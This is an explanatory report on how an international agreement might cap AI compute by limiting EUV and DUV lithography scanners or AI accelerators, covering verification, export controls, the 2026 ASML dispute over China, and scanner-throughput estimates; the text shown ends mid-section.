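# Limiting AI compute by capping chipmaking machines or by capping AI chips

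## How AI chips are made, and where a cap could be placed

Large AI models are trained and run on specialized chips called AI accelerators, which data centers install by the tens of thousands. The combined computing power of these chips, or compute, roughly limits how large a model anyone can train and how many copies of it can run. Some researchers think AI development is moving faster than anyone can make it safe, and a few of them have proposed that states agree to limit the world's compute by limiting hardware production.

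An agreement to limit AI compute could count the machines that print the most advanced chips, the accelerators themselves, or the special memory that sits beside them. There are a few hundred of the machines, all built by the Dutch company ASML. They are hard to hide, but they also print processors for phones and PCs and much ordinary memory. A limit on accelerators would leave those products alone, but inspectors would have to watch closely what comes out of the factories. As of December 2026, no limit of either kind is in force, so the evidence for judging them comes from export controls, industry figures, draft treaties and older arms-control agreements.

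### From blank wafer to finished accelerator

A chip begins as a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. The chip factory, or fab, coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and loads it into a lithography scanner, which projects a pattern of light onto the film. The pattern comes from a mask, a plate that carries the drawing for one layer of one chip design. The fab then develops the film, etches the pattern into the wafer or deposits material along it, and starts again with the next mask. An advanced chip needs dozens of layers, and the wafer spends months in the fab.

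A scanner prints the pattern on whatever mask is loaded. It can work on phone processors and AI accelerators on the same day, and an outside observer of the machine couldn't tell which it was printing. Each mask, however, is specific to one chip design. The largest chipmakers produce most of their own advanced masks, and a few specialist firms supply the rest.

Printing the finest layers requires an EUV scanner, which uses extreme-ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes these scanners. One can cost about $400 million, is roughly the size of a double-decker bus and has more than 100,000 parts, according to Berliner Zeitung's *USA sperren ASML-Technologie für China*, which takes the figures from the Financial Times. Scanner output can be measured in EUV passes, each of which is one exposure of one whole wafer.

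Older DUV scanners use deep-ultraviolet light, which has a much longer wavelength than the extreme-ultraviolet light used in newer scanners. A fab can still make fairly advanced chips with them by splitting one fine layer into several coarser exposures, each with its own mask, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon all sell DUV scanners, and Engelsberg Ideas' *ASML and the West's technology dilemma* mentions reports that China has begun to build its own, relying heavily on Dutch technology.

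For an accelerator, the fab prints logic dies, the rectangles of silicon cut from the wafer that do the arithmetic. These dies tend to be close to the largest size a scanner can expose in one shot, so a wafer holds only about sixty. If the process has, say, twenty EUV layers, each needing one pass through the scanner, each die accounts for about a third of a pass, or somewhat more once faulty dies are discarded. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which reviews treaty proposals for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit. Samsung and Intel also run EUV scanners for logic, on a smaller scale.

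A logic die this fast would be idle much of the time, with no data to process, if its memory sat on a separate part of the circuit board. Most accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The manufacturer thins several memory dies, stacks them, and connects them with wires that run vertically through the stack, which is then placed right next to the logic die. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM. These companies use EUV scanners for some layers of their newest memory, so a limit on scanners would also affect HBM.

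Packaging puts one or more logic dies and several HBM stacks onto a shared base, whose very fine wiring connects them. TSMC dominates this step with a process called CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or yield. Engineers test the dies on the wafer before packaging, to avoid wasting costly memory on a defective die, and test the whole package afterward. TSMC shares the testing with a number of contract test houses. An inspector could count finished accelerators only after these steps.

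AI chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor way to measure output. A more useful measure is the gigawatt of AI chips, meaning enough chips to fill a data center that draws one gigawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten put 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of comparison, at about 10 megawatts, so a gigawatt is about a million H100s.

### Scanner caps and product caps

A scanner cap limits the number or the printing capacity of EUV scanners. A product cap limits the output of AI accelerators or of HBM. The production chain offers these handholds:

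| What the agreement limits | What it could count | Who makes it | What else depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Machines, or EUV passes | ASML | Phone and PC processors, ordinary memory |
| AI accelerators | Finished chips, or gigawatts of AI chips | TSMC for almost all logic dies and most packaging | Little, if the definition of an accelerator holds |
| HBM | Stacks, or gigabytes | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Some scientific and networking chips |

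Two properties matter when comparing the caps. One is enforceability, which covers how likely a breach is to be detected and answered, how soon, and how much access to factories this requires. The criteria of likelihood and timing come from Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, calls for warning signs that are "early and reliable". "Early" means before the cheating state has gained any meaningful advantage, and "reliable" means that detection is very likely. The paper separates methods that a state can use without the suspected state's permission, such as satellite images and customs records, from methods that need permission, such as inspecting fabs to establish how many chips they produce. Wasil, Reed and colleagues expect states to resist inspections and similar methods as intrusive, especially when they distrust each other.

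Precision is the degree to which a cap limits AI compute and nothing else. A cap can be imprecise because of its burden on other chips or because of leakage. The burden is the loss it causes to products it was not meant to limit. Leakage is AI compute that someone produces despite the cap, either by cheating or by using a lawful substitute.

Capping the machines that make a product may not reduce the output of that product. Suppose a town has too much white bread. Its 20 ovens bake 500 loaves a day each, and 2,000 of the 10,000 loaves are white. The council could allow only 10 ovens, which an inspector could count from the street because ovens are big and have chimneys. Total output would fall to 5,000 loaves. But if white bread earns the most, the bakers will keep making 2,000 white loaves and cut brown loaves, which nobody objected to, from 8,000 to 3,000.

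Suppose the council allows 20 ovens but only 1,000 white loaves. The loaf limit doesn't affect brown bread, but the inspector has to be in every bakery every day, and a baker who adds a spoonful of rye may claim that the loaf is no longer white. The loaf limit is more precise than the oven limit, which is easy to enforce but also restricts brown bread. It stays precise only as long as bakers can't get around the definition of white bread.

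Both kinds of cap have weaknesses that can be remedied, usually by borrowing from the other. The classic tool for enforcing a cap on AI chips is the material balance, an audit that checks whether what entered a factory equals what left it plus scrap and stock. The classic remedy for a cap on chipmaking machines is to exempt a class of chips or a whole factory. An exemption makes the cap more precise, but someone then has to check that an exempt factory makes only the chips it is allowed to make.

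### Caps and export controls

A cap limits total production, including that of the country imposing it, whereas an export control keeps goods from a rival and lets domestic production grow. Governments have used export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines for years. People often confuse these controls with caps because both restrict the same narrow supply chain.

The latest American rule restricts who can use advanced AI chips but does not reduce the number of chips in the world. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centers abroad. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. Export controls on chipmaking machines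 don't cap the total either. ASML may not sell EUV scanners to China, but it can sell as many as it can build to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

An export control also gives the target state a strong reason to develop substitutes and no reason to help inspectors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, while they try to build up a domestic supply (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has warned that controls that go too far make China desperate and speed up its efforts to build rival machines. His company sells scanners, so one should discount his warning a little, but the mechanism is plausible. A cap, by contrast, requires both sides to give something up and lets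 each see that the other has done so, which removes part of the motive to develop substitutes but not the motive to cheat.

Export controls offer a first test of whether anyone can keep track of EUV scanners. In July 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that the US government believed one might have reached China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there and could account for every installed machine through remote telemetry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. Both parties have an interest in the answer, and a treaty could hardly rest on the manufacturer's word alone. Still, the possibility of a single missing scanner was enough to cause a dispute between a government and the manufacturer, which could not happen over a single AI chip.

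### Who has proposed what

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for an AI treaty and found only two that would cap chip production: a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, and a 2025 plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. Only these two include export controls on chipmaking equipment. Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a certain size, measured in total arithmetic operations. The two with production caps are the strictest, with limits of 10^24 and 10^25, while the other two set the limit at 10^27. Wasil and colleagues put the largest models of 2024 at about 10^25. People seem to propose production caps when they want to stop the growth of AI, not merely supervise it.

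Three of the eight proposals in the review's table provide for inspections of fabs, but neither of the two with production caps does. Both provide for tracking chips through production, which may cover some of the same ground, since the table's categories are broad. But enforcing a cap depends on an accurate figure for output, which someone has to establish inside the fab.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that production is an attractive point for a cap because chips that already exist are hard to find. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips counted by the research group Epoch AI, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them, leaving 4.5 million whose owners are harder to identify. Satellites can detect a data center with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, but one with 100 fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. New chips all come from a handful of factories,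 which a treaty could halt in the worst case. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that nobody today could build a secret fab capable of making frontier chips.

This is a good argument for monitoring production, but it has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It assesses only technical feasibility, leaving out law, commerce and sovereignty. It also excludes consumer graphics chips and does not work out how the United States and China would check on each other. A production cap also would not limit the 20 million chips already in use.

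Other writers would skip the treaty and start with ASML. In an opinion piece from the summer of 2026, reposted on Formosa Deportiva, one of them asks the European Union to ban exports of ASML's machines outright. The writer thinks an international agreement is unlikely because each state fears being at the mercy of whoever wins the AI race. The writer argues that Europe could act alone because it controls a choke point, and that it has a reason to, since it is falling behind in AI and would stop losing ground if everyone stopped advancing. The writer also wants Europe to act soon, because its leverage will fade as more scanners leave the Netherlands and as China and the United States learn to copy them.

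This would formally be an export control, but it singles out no rival, and since nearly all advanced fabs are outside the EU, it would work much like a scanner cap that one party imposes on the rest. Fabs would keep making chips with the scanners they already have, so output would more or less level off. The piece therefore overstates the effect when it says that without ASML's machines there are no chips.

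The political argument is weaker still. The author expects the United States to retaliate by cutting ASML off from its American suppliers, and believes Europe would come out ahead anyway. But without those suppliers, ASML could not build scanners for anyone, including Europeans. The Dutch government's behavior under pressure also counts against the idea. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would push allies to tighten their controls on chipmaking tools for China, including the servicing of some DUV scanners. Tech Policy Press points out that the Dutch government responded by sending a delegation to lobby against the bill, and did not use ASML as a threat. The tone was sharper by late November, when the Dutch trade minister told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill and would consider countermeasures if it passed. This account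 comes from *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper that draws on Reuters and Bloomberg. Even so, the Dutch government's aim is to keep ASML selling.

A related forum post, *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage*, adds that the EU also has Carl Zeiss, the German company that supplies the optics for EUV scanners. In the Dutch daily De Volkskrant, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten (a co-author of the review above) argued that only organizations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control should be able to buy ASML's best scanners. They were mainly concerned with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Their proposal would restrict who can buy the scanners but would not cap the total. In *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, the trade journalist van Gerven (2026)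 replied that only international agreements can put meaningful guardrails on AI.

### The politics in December 2026

International agreement is some way off. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow its most advanced work. Within days, President Donald Trump rejected the idea, saying America must stay ahead of China, and Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Later that month, the two governments agreed to hold talks on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, with a November deadline for the first meeting (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

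Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be, when negotiations would start or how the guardrails would apply. Bessent described a more definite understanding, that neither country would launch a major military operation without a human involved in the decision. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. It also quotes Trump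 opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

None of these commitments covers the production of chips or of the machines that print them. China's official account of the meeting did not mention AI chips. Two days before the meeting, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new American export rule. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

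## Counting EUV scanners and checking the count

A cap on EUV scanners works only if each side believes the other's count. No agreement yet requires a full accounting of the scanners, but arms inspections already use similar steps.

### The procedure

Each party first declares every EUV scanner on its territory, including laboratory and home-built machines. For each one, it gives the serial number, model, owner and building, and says whether the scanner is running, in storage or scrapped. ASML separately provides a list of every scanner it has built and where each one went. Inspectors compare the two lists and ask about any scanner that appears on only one, but this comparison can't reveal a scanner that is missing from both.

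Inspectors then visit every declared site and read the serial numbers. In the spring of 2026 ASML counted 314 scanners in operation worldwide, according to The Straits Times' *US tells ASML it is concerned China may have top chip tool*, a Bloomberg report. A team that checked two a day would need 157 working days, so ten teams could finish in about three weeks. The teams should also record the serial numbers of the main modules, such as the light source and the mirrors, since a fab could move these between scanners. This baseline inspection would expose a declared scanner that has disappeared, or a supposedly scrapped one that still prints wafers. Inspectors don't need to see masks, wafers or process settings for this, so a chipmaker should find it easier to accept than a check on output.

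A register of serial numbers keeps this one-time count up to date. The number of scanners at the start of the year, plus deliveries and minus scrapped machines, must equal the number that inspectors find at the end. ASML sold 17 EUV scanners in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, so a small office at the factory could log each one as it left. The register would immediately show if ASML delivered more than the cap allows.

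Owners also have to give notice before they move a scanner, so that inspectors can watch the crates leave one fab and arrive at another. Without notice, inspectors couldn't tell whether a scanner in transit was going to a declared fab or a secret one.

Remote monitoring covers the time between inspectors' visits. ASML already has a data link to its EUV scanners and says it can detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity". The connection would drop if someone unplugged a scanner to take it away, but also if the fab lost power. The agreement therefore needs a rule for lost connections, for instance that inspectors may visit within a few days. Inspectors would also want their own sealed sensor on each scanner, because an owner who controls the network could send ASML old data.

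Inspectors need proof that a retired scanner has been scrapped, because it can be used for parts and may still work. ASML lists 26 EUV scanners as decommissioned, about one in thirteen of all it has built. It says it knows where each of them is, which suggests that at least some still exist. Inspectors could watch the owner destroy the mirrors and the light source, which are among the hardest parts to replace, and then remove those parts' numbers from the register.

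If a party breaks the cap, ASML could stop sending it parts and engineers. EUV scanners need constant upkeep from ASML's employees, so the party's output would probably begin to fall within months. But monitoring the scanners also depends on those engineers and the data link, so withdrawing all support would end the monitoring just when the other side wants it most. Withholding new scanners and upgrades first would be wiser.

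The sanction also works much better against some countries than others. China has no ASML-built EUV scanners, as far as anyone has shown, so it has no EUV service to lose. The United States would be hard to punish too, because ASML's California subsidiary, Cymer, supplies its light sources.

### The dispute of 2026

EUV scanners are hard to smuggle. The most advanced ones weigh 180 metric tons, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*. Even so, ASML could not dispel Commerce Secretary Lutnick's suspicion that one had reached China.

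After a meeting with him in April, the company circulated a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". It listed the 314 scanners in operation and the 26 decommissioned ones, and placed none in China. The company also claimed that customers cannot remove, transport or relocate a scanner without ASML, because the handling is so specialized. The Straits Times reports that the Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had any evidence, and that it was unclear what information from ASML would satisfy the administration.

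People briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded", according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said on July 2 that his government was not investigating it. No evidence seems to have come out since, and by autumn the American and Dutch governments were arguing mostly about DUV scanners.

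ASML is probably right that no complete scanner is in China. The Economist reports that many industry experts also think it highly unlikely that one is there, but that some believe components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. ASML denies having shipped any part specially designed for an EUV scanner to China, but its denial doesn't cover shipments by others. A register of complete scanners would not include separately shipped components, which is another reason to number the main modules, including spares.

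American officials did not accept the figures in the document, all of which came from ASML, even though the Netherlands is an ally and ASML has strong reasons to keep Washington happy. Chinese officials would have even less reason to accept ASML's word that the United States has no undeclared scanners, because the US can put so much pressure on the company.

Rivals would therefore need a check that doesn't start from the seller's data, such as a count based on what ASML's suppliers delivered. Besides the optics from Zeiss, each scanner needs lasers and amplifiers from Trumpf, another German company, as heise online's *EUV Lithography* explains. If Zeiss had delivered optics for 350 scanners and ASML had reported building 340, the ten extra sets would need explaining, though some would be spares. Both suppliers depend on ASML for business, so inspectors should see their production records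 and not just a summary.

Inspectors also have to decide how many scanners to visit each year. If one of the 314 were missing, a random check of 31 would have only a 10 percent chance of discovering it. If 30 were missing, the same check would discover at least one of them about 96 percent of the time. One scanner is only about 0.3 percent of the fleet, so a breach that noticeably changed the world's compute would involve many scanners, and sampling is good enough to catch that. Sampling would probably miss a single stolen scanner, which matters mainly because engineers could take it apart and copy it. To guard against that, inspectors would have to check every scanner or rely on sensors.

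### Machines and printing capacity

Even a trusted count of scanners doesn't determine how many wafers they can print. The light-sensitive film on a wafer needs a certain dose of light, measured in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). A stronger light source delivers that dose sooner, and a faster wafer stage shortens the time between exposures.

ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* lists the 2019 scanner's speed as at least 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 mJ/cm² and at least 135 at 30 mJ/cm². A fab that can use the lower dose gets about a quarter more wafers from the same machine. Later models are faster at the higher dose. Van Gerven gives 160 wafers an hour for the NXE:3600D and more than 220 for its successor, the NXE:3800E. ASML expects about 330 by 2030, as it raises the light source's power from 600 to 1,000 watts, according to Evertiq (2026).

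| Scanner | Wafers per hour | Dose (mJ/cm²) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400C | 170 | 20 | ASML |
| NXE:3400C | 135 | 30 | ASML |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 30 | van Gerven |
| NXE:3800E | 220 | 30 | van Gerven |
| Planned for 2030 | 330 | not stated | Evertiq |

The figure for 2030 is a plan. ASML told heise online that its tests of the 1,000-watt source were a research milestone, not a commercial one, and that other parts of the scanner still have to change to withstand the power and keep up with the speed. The trend may still continue beyond 2030. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports a projection of 400 to 500 wafers an hour.

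If a treaty froze the fleet at 314 scanners and ASML then made each one 30 percent faster, the fleet could print as many wafers as 408 of the old scanners, a gain equivalent to about 94 machines. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, ASML would need more than 16 months to deliver that many new scanners. Speeding up the whole fleet from 160 to 220 wafers an hour per scanner, a 37.5 percent increase, would be equivalent to adding about 118 machines. The number of extra AI chips would depend on how many passes each chip needs.

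Chipmakers can upgrade the scanners they already own to make them faster. ASML's annual report for 2025 mentions a significant number of upgrades of installed machines to the NXE:3800E standard. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* cites these upgrades as part of the reason ASML's service and upgrade sales rose by 26 percent that year, to €8.2 billion. In October 2026 ASML said it could not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, even though it plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in each of those years, and that it would make up part of the shortage by upgrading existing tools (CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply*). A cap on the number of scanners would create a much worse shortage and push chipmakers to upgrade more. The SALT agreements of the 1970s had a similar flaw, since they limited missile launchers while the number of warheads per launcher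 grew.

A simple fix is to cap total rated capacity instead of the number of scanners. The register would list each scanner's wafers per hour at a standard dose, and the cap would apply to the sum. A fleet of 314 scanners rated at 160 wafers an hour would use up a cap of about 50,000, and an owner who upgraded one to 220 would have to retire capacity elsewhere. Inspectors would need little more access than for a plain count, provided that ASML reports every upgrade and inspectors can check the installed modules. Smaller loopholes would remain, because a fab could get more wafers from its scanners by lowering the dose or reducing the hours they spend under repair. ASML says it is working on the availability of its installed scanners.

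The other option is to cap EUV passes. Running nonstop, an NXE:3800E at 220 wafers an hour would make about 1.9 million passes a year, and an NXE:3600D at 160 would make about 1.4 million. A party with an allowance of 100 million passes could use it up in a year with 52 of the faster scanners or 71 of the slower ones. Upgrading its scanners or lowering the dose would make each pass cheaper but would not give it more passes.

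Inspectors need each scanner's log for this, or at least a running total of its use. Chipmakers would object, because the log's hourly figures show how busy a fab is and may reveal something about its yield and customers. A sealed counter that reports one number a month would reveal much less. Inspectors could check that number against the wafers the fab buys, the electricity the scanner draws and how often its light source needs new parts. But they would have to do this in every fab all year, whereas counting scanners requires only occasional visits.

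A cap on passes also leaves spare capacity in place. If a party's scanners run at 60 percent to stay within the allowance, it can quit the agreement and print two thirds more wafers the following week. Under a cap on scanners or on rated capacity, it would first have to buy or build more machines, which would give its rivals many months' warning. Rated capacity therefore looks like the better choice for enforcement, because it deals with most of the upgrade problem and gives rivals time to respond. A count of passes could supplement it in fabs where inspectors already have access.

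### Chinese EUV scanners

ASML's records don't cover scanners that somebody else builds. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in China, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year and was testing it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype can generate EUV light but has not produced a working chip, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, which draws on The Korea Herald.

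Estimates of when it will do so differ widely. The Chinese government wants working chips by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Most of the industry experts in The Economist's account think 2028 is unrealistic and say a fully functional machine could take a decade, though they concede China is moving faster than they expected. The experts in The Tribune's account doubt that even a decade will be enough. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as success, since a laboratory could print a few working chips years before a fab could run the machine day and night at a tolerable cost.

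The light source gives some idea of how far China is from making its own commercial EUV scanners. In the autumn of 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a source that it says produces 15 watts, while commercial scanners use more than 600. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that the company seems to measure the light at the plasma, before the losses on the way to the wafer, so the real gap is probably wider. The company displayed the source at a trade fair without switching it on and expects to need three to five years to bring it to market. ASML took about twelve years to get from demonstration machines with about 10 watts in 2007 to volume production around 2019. China's engineers may well need less time, because they know that the method works and some of them learned it at ASML. They also have to master the mirrors and the rest of the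 machine.

An agreement should therefore define an EUV scanner by what it does, so that the cap covers machines from any builder. Enforcing this in China would be much harder than counting ASML's scanners, because no manufacturer's data link or outside service engineer would reveal a Chinese-built one. Inspectors would need the right to visit sites that China has not declared, and other governments would rely on their intelligence services to find those sites. Reuters found out about the Shenzhen prototype, which suggests that a project with so many people is hard to keep secret. But the news came out months after the team had finished the machine. That delay is harmless for a first prototype, which prints few chips if any. By the time China can build these scanners in series, the agreement would need a way to detect them sooner.

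### Advanced chips from DUV scanners

The larger gap is that a cap counting only EUV scanners would not limit the AI accelerators that Chinese chipmakers already produce with immersion DUV scanners. These scanners hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022, made by splitting the finest layers into several exposures (the smaller the number, the newer the generation). It now makes processors for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. About 40 percent of the chips on a wafer are usable with this method, against the usual 80, according to industry insiders in an Economist article that the Hindustan Times carried in December 2026. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cite yields as low as 20 percent for SMIC's newer 5-nanometre process and costs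 40 to 50 percent above those of TSMC. A company that had to make a profit on such chips might give up, but Huawei has government backing and can't buy better ones.

China imported roughly 90 immersion scanners a year in 2024 and 2025, close to two thirds of ASML's exports of them, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft told the ChinaTalk podcast. One estimate puts China's stock of DUV machines at 340 or more, over twice what its fabs had when 2023 ended. (Coincidentally, ASML has also built 340 EUV scanners.) Brown, Fedasiuk and Torres all want tighter export controls, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but The Economist, which opposes the latest bill, gives similar figures.

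Making Huawei's chips takes surprisingly few of these scanners. According to the American Enterprise Institute's report, one machine can make at most 2.4 million passes a year. A 7-nanometre wafer goes through more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which need two to four exposures each, so it needs between 90 and 115 passes. With 60 large dies on a wafer and a yield of 40 percent, each wafer gives 24 good dies. Huawei's goal of 1.6 million dies for 2026 would then take about 67,000 wafers and fewer than 8 million passes. Three or four scanners running nonstop could make that many passes, as could seven running at half that speed. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that scanners don't currently limit Huawei's production. Memory, packaging and the other tools in the fab are more likely to be the constraint.

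Brown's group looked at how many AI chips China could make with its present stock of immersion scanners if it solved those other problems. He said that even if every scanner printed only AI chips, China would make about a tenth of what the United States does and could not catch up before 2035. If imports continue at the recent rate, he sees some scenarios in which China comes close to parity within ten years.

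These comparisons assume that American production keeps growing. Under a scanner cap it would level off, and the same number of Chinese chips would be a larger share of the world's total. Leakage through DUV scanners is therefore a bigger problem for a cap than for today's export controls, and it grows as the cap gets tighter. The United States would be very unlikely to sign an agreement that froze its own fabs while letting SMIC expand.

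Chinese-made DUV scanners will add to the stock slowly at first. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, has delivered its first five immersion machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). It plans to build 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT as the first buyers, according to CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026), which cites The Information. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130. Brown doesn't expect China to build significant numbers of DUV scanners good enough for AI chips until some time in the 2030s. If he is right, China will get such scanners mainly through imports this decade, and an agreement could still cover most of the world's DUV scanners by counting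 what ASML and its Japanese competitors sell.

### Counting DUV scanners too

A cap that also covered immersion DUV scanners would close most of this gap, but it would restrict the production of other chips much more. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. It could not expand that production without new DUV scanners, so the cap could leave carmakers waiting for parts that cost a few dollars. Older kinds of memory chip depend on the same scanners.

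Inspectors would also have more machines to count. ASML sold 45 immersion scanners in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 17 EUV scanners. It makes about 90 percent of immersion scanners, so inspectors would also have to track other manufacturers, including Chinese ones that are not used to reporting to anyone abroad.

Fedasiuk and Torres propose to separate dangerous machines from harmless ones by measurable features, such as lens aperture and how accurately the machine aligns one layer with the next. These features would rule out the oldest DUV scanners as a danger, because those scanners can't print fine layers. They would not separate machines for car chips from machines for AI chips, because the same machine can print both. According to Brown, the NXT:1980i, an ASML model that China may still import, is good enough for 7-nanometre logic, and SMIC has been testing a scanner designed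 for 28-nanometre chips on 7-nanometre ones.

The parties could instead register immersion scanners without limiting them. Inspectors would know where each one is and could concentrate on the few fabs equipped to make advanced chips. Registration would not affect the car industry. But it also would not stop SMIC from using its scanners to make more accelerators, so the parties would still need some limit on what the advanced fabs produce.

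The United States is meanwhile trying to restrict DUV scanners without China's consent. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would cut Chinese chipmakers off from many of the DUV machines they can still buy. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt comparable restrictions, with a possible extension of up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If they refused, the US Commerce Department would have to extend American rules to their companies' equipment. Congress had not passed the bill as of December 4, 2026. But *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that the last committee chairman whose consent it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

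The dispute over servicing in this bill is relevant to the sanction in a scanner cap. DUV scanners need specialized maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it on site in China. An earlier version of the bill would have banned this work on restricted machines. Critics warned that Chinese firms would then take the scanners apart and copy them, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A lithography veteran who writes under the name Lithos Graphein expects that Shanghai Aishengna would take over the machines, hire ASML's local staff and mine the data. The version now going into the defence bill lets ASML keep servicing restricted machines with American permission. A treaty could similarly make ASML's service in China conditional on access for inspectors. China would then have a reason to let them in, at least until it can maintain the scanners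 without ASML.

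## What a scanner cap does to AI and to other chips

Even if every party complied with a scanner cap, it might barely affect AI companies at first, because chipmakers would still decide how to divide the permitted scanner time among accelerators, phone processors and memory. The effect on AI depends on how much scanner time AI chips use, and on which buyers get less when there isn't enough for everyone.

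### How many scanners a gigawatt takes

Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip supply chain to AI labs, chip companies and hedge funds. In a March 2026 podcast interview, *Dylan Patel — Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI*, he worked out how many EUV scanners it takes to make a gigawatt of AI chips, using the example of Rubin, the accelerator Nvidia was about to launch. He said a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 wafers of memory.

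A 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 lithography steps, 20 of which use EUV, so the 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million EUV passes. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million. Patel doesn't break down the remaining 900,000 passes, but most of them must go to memory. Even if each 5-nanometre wafer also needed 20 passes, those wafers would account for only 120,000. That would leave 780,000 passes for memory, or four to five per memory wafer. Memory makers would then do nearly 40 percent of the EUV work needed to make an accelerator.

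Patel assumes that a scanner exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so one scanner makes 75 × 0.9 × 8,760, or about 591,000, passes a year. A gigawatt of AI chips needs 2 million passes, so making that many chips in a year takes 3.4 scanners, which he rounds up to 3.5. Those scanners can supply another gigawatt of chips each year they run.

The figure of 75 wafers an hour is less than half of the ratings for ASML's recent scanners. Patel says that he left out improvements in speed for simplicity. His figure may still be closer to what fabs achieve, because many layers may need more light than the ratings assume. The fleet also includes older, slower machines, and a scanner sometimes has to wait for wafers. The choice of speed makes a big difference to the result:

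| Wafers per hour | Basis | Passes per scanner a year | Scanners per gigawatt a year | Most that 314 scanners could make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Patel | 591,000 | 3.4, rounded to 3.5 | about 90 gigawatts |
| 160 | NXE:3600D rating | 1.26 million | 1.6 | about 200 gigawatts |
| 220 | NXE:3800E rating | 1.73 million | 1.2 | about 270 gigawatts |

(All rows assume 2 million passes per gigawatt and 90 percent running time.)

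Negotiators who relied on the wrong row could miss their target by a factor of two or three. Suppose they wanted to hold AI to 20 gigawatts a year and allowed 70 scanners. If the scanners actually ran at 160 wafers an hour, the fleet could make 44 gigawatts. Negotiators would need logs from working fabs before setting a scanner cap. Capping EUV passes instead, at about 40 million a year for 20 gigawatts, would avoid the problem.

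Patel's figure gives a simple formula for the effect of a scanner cap:

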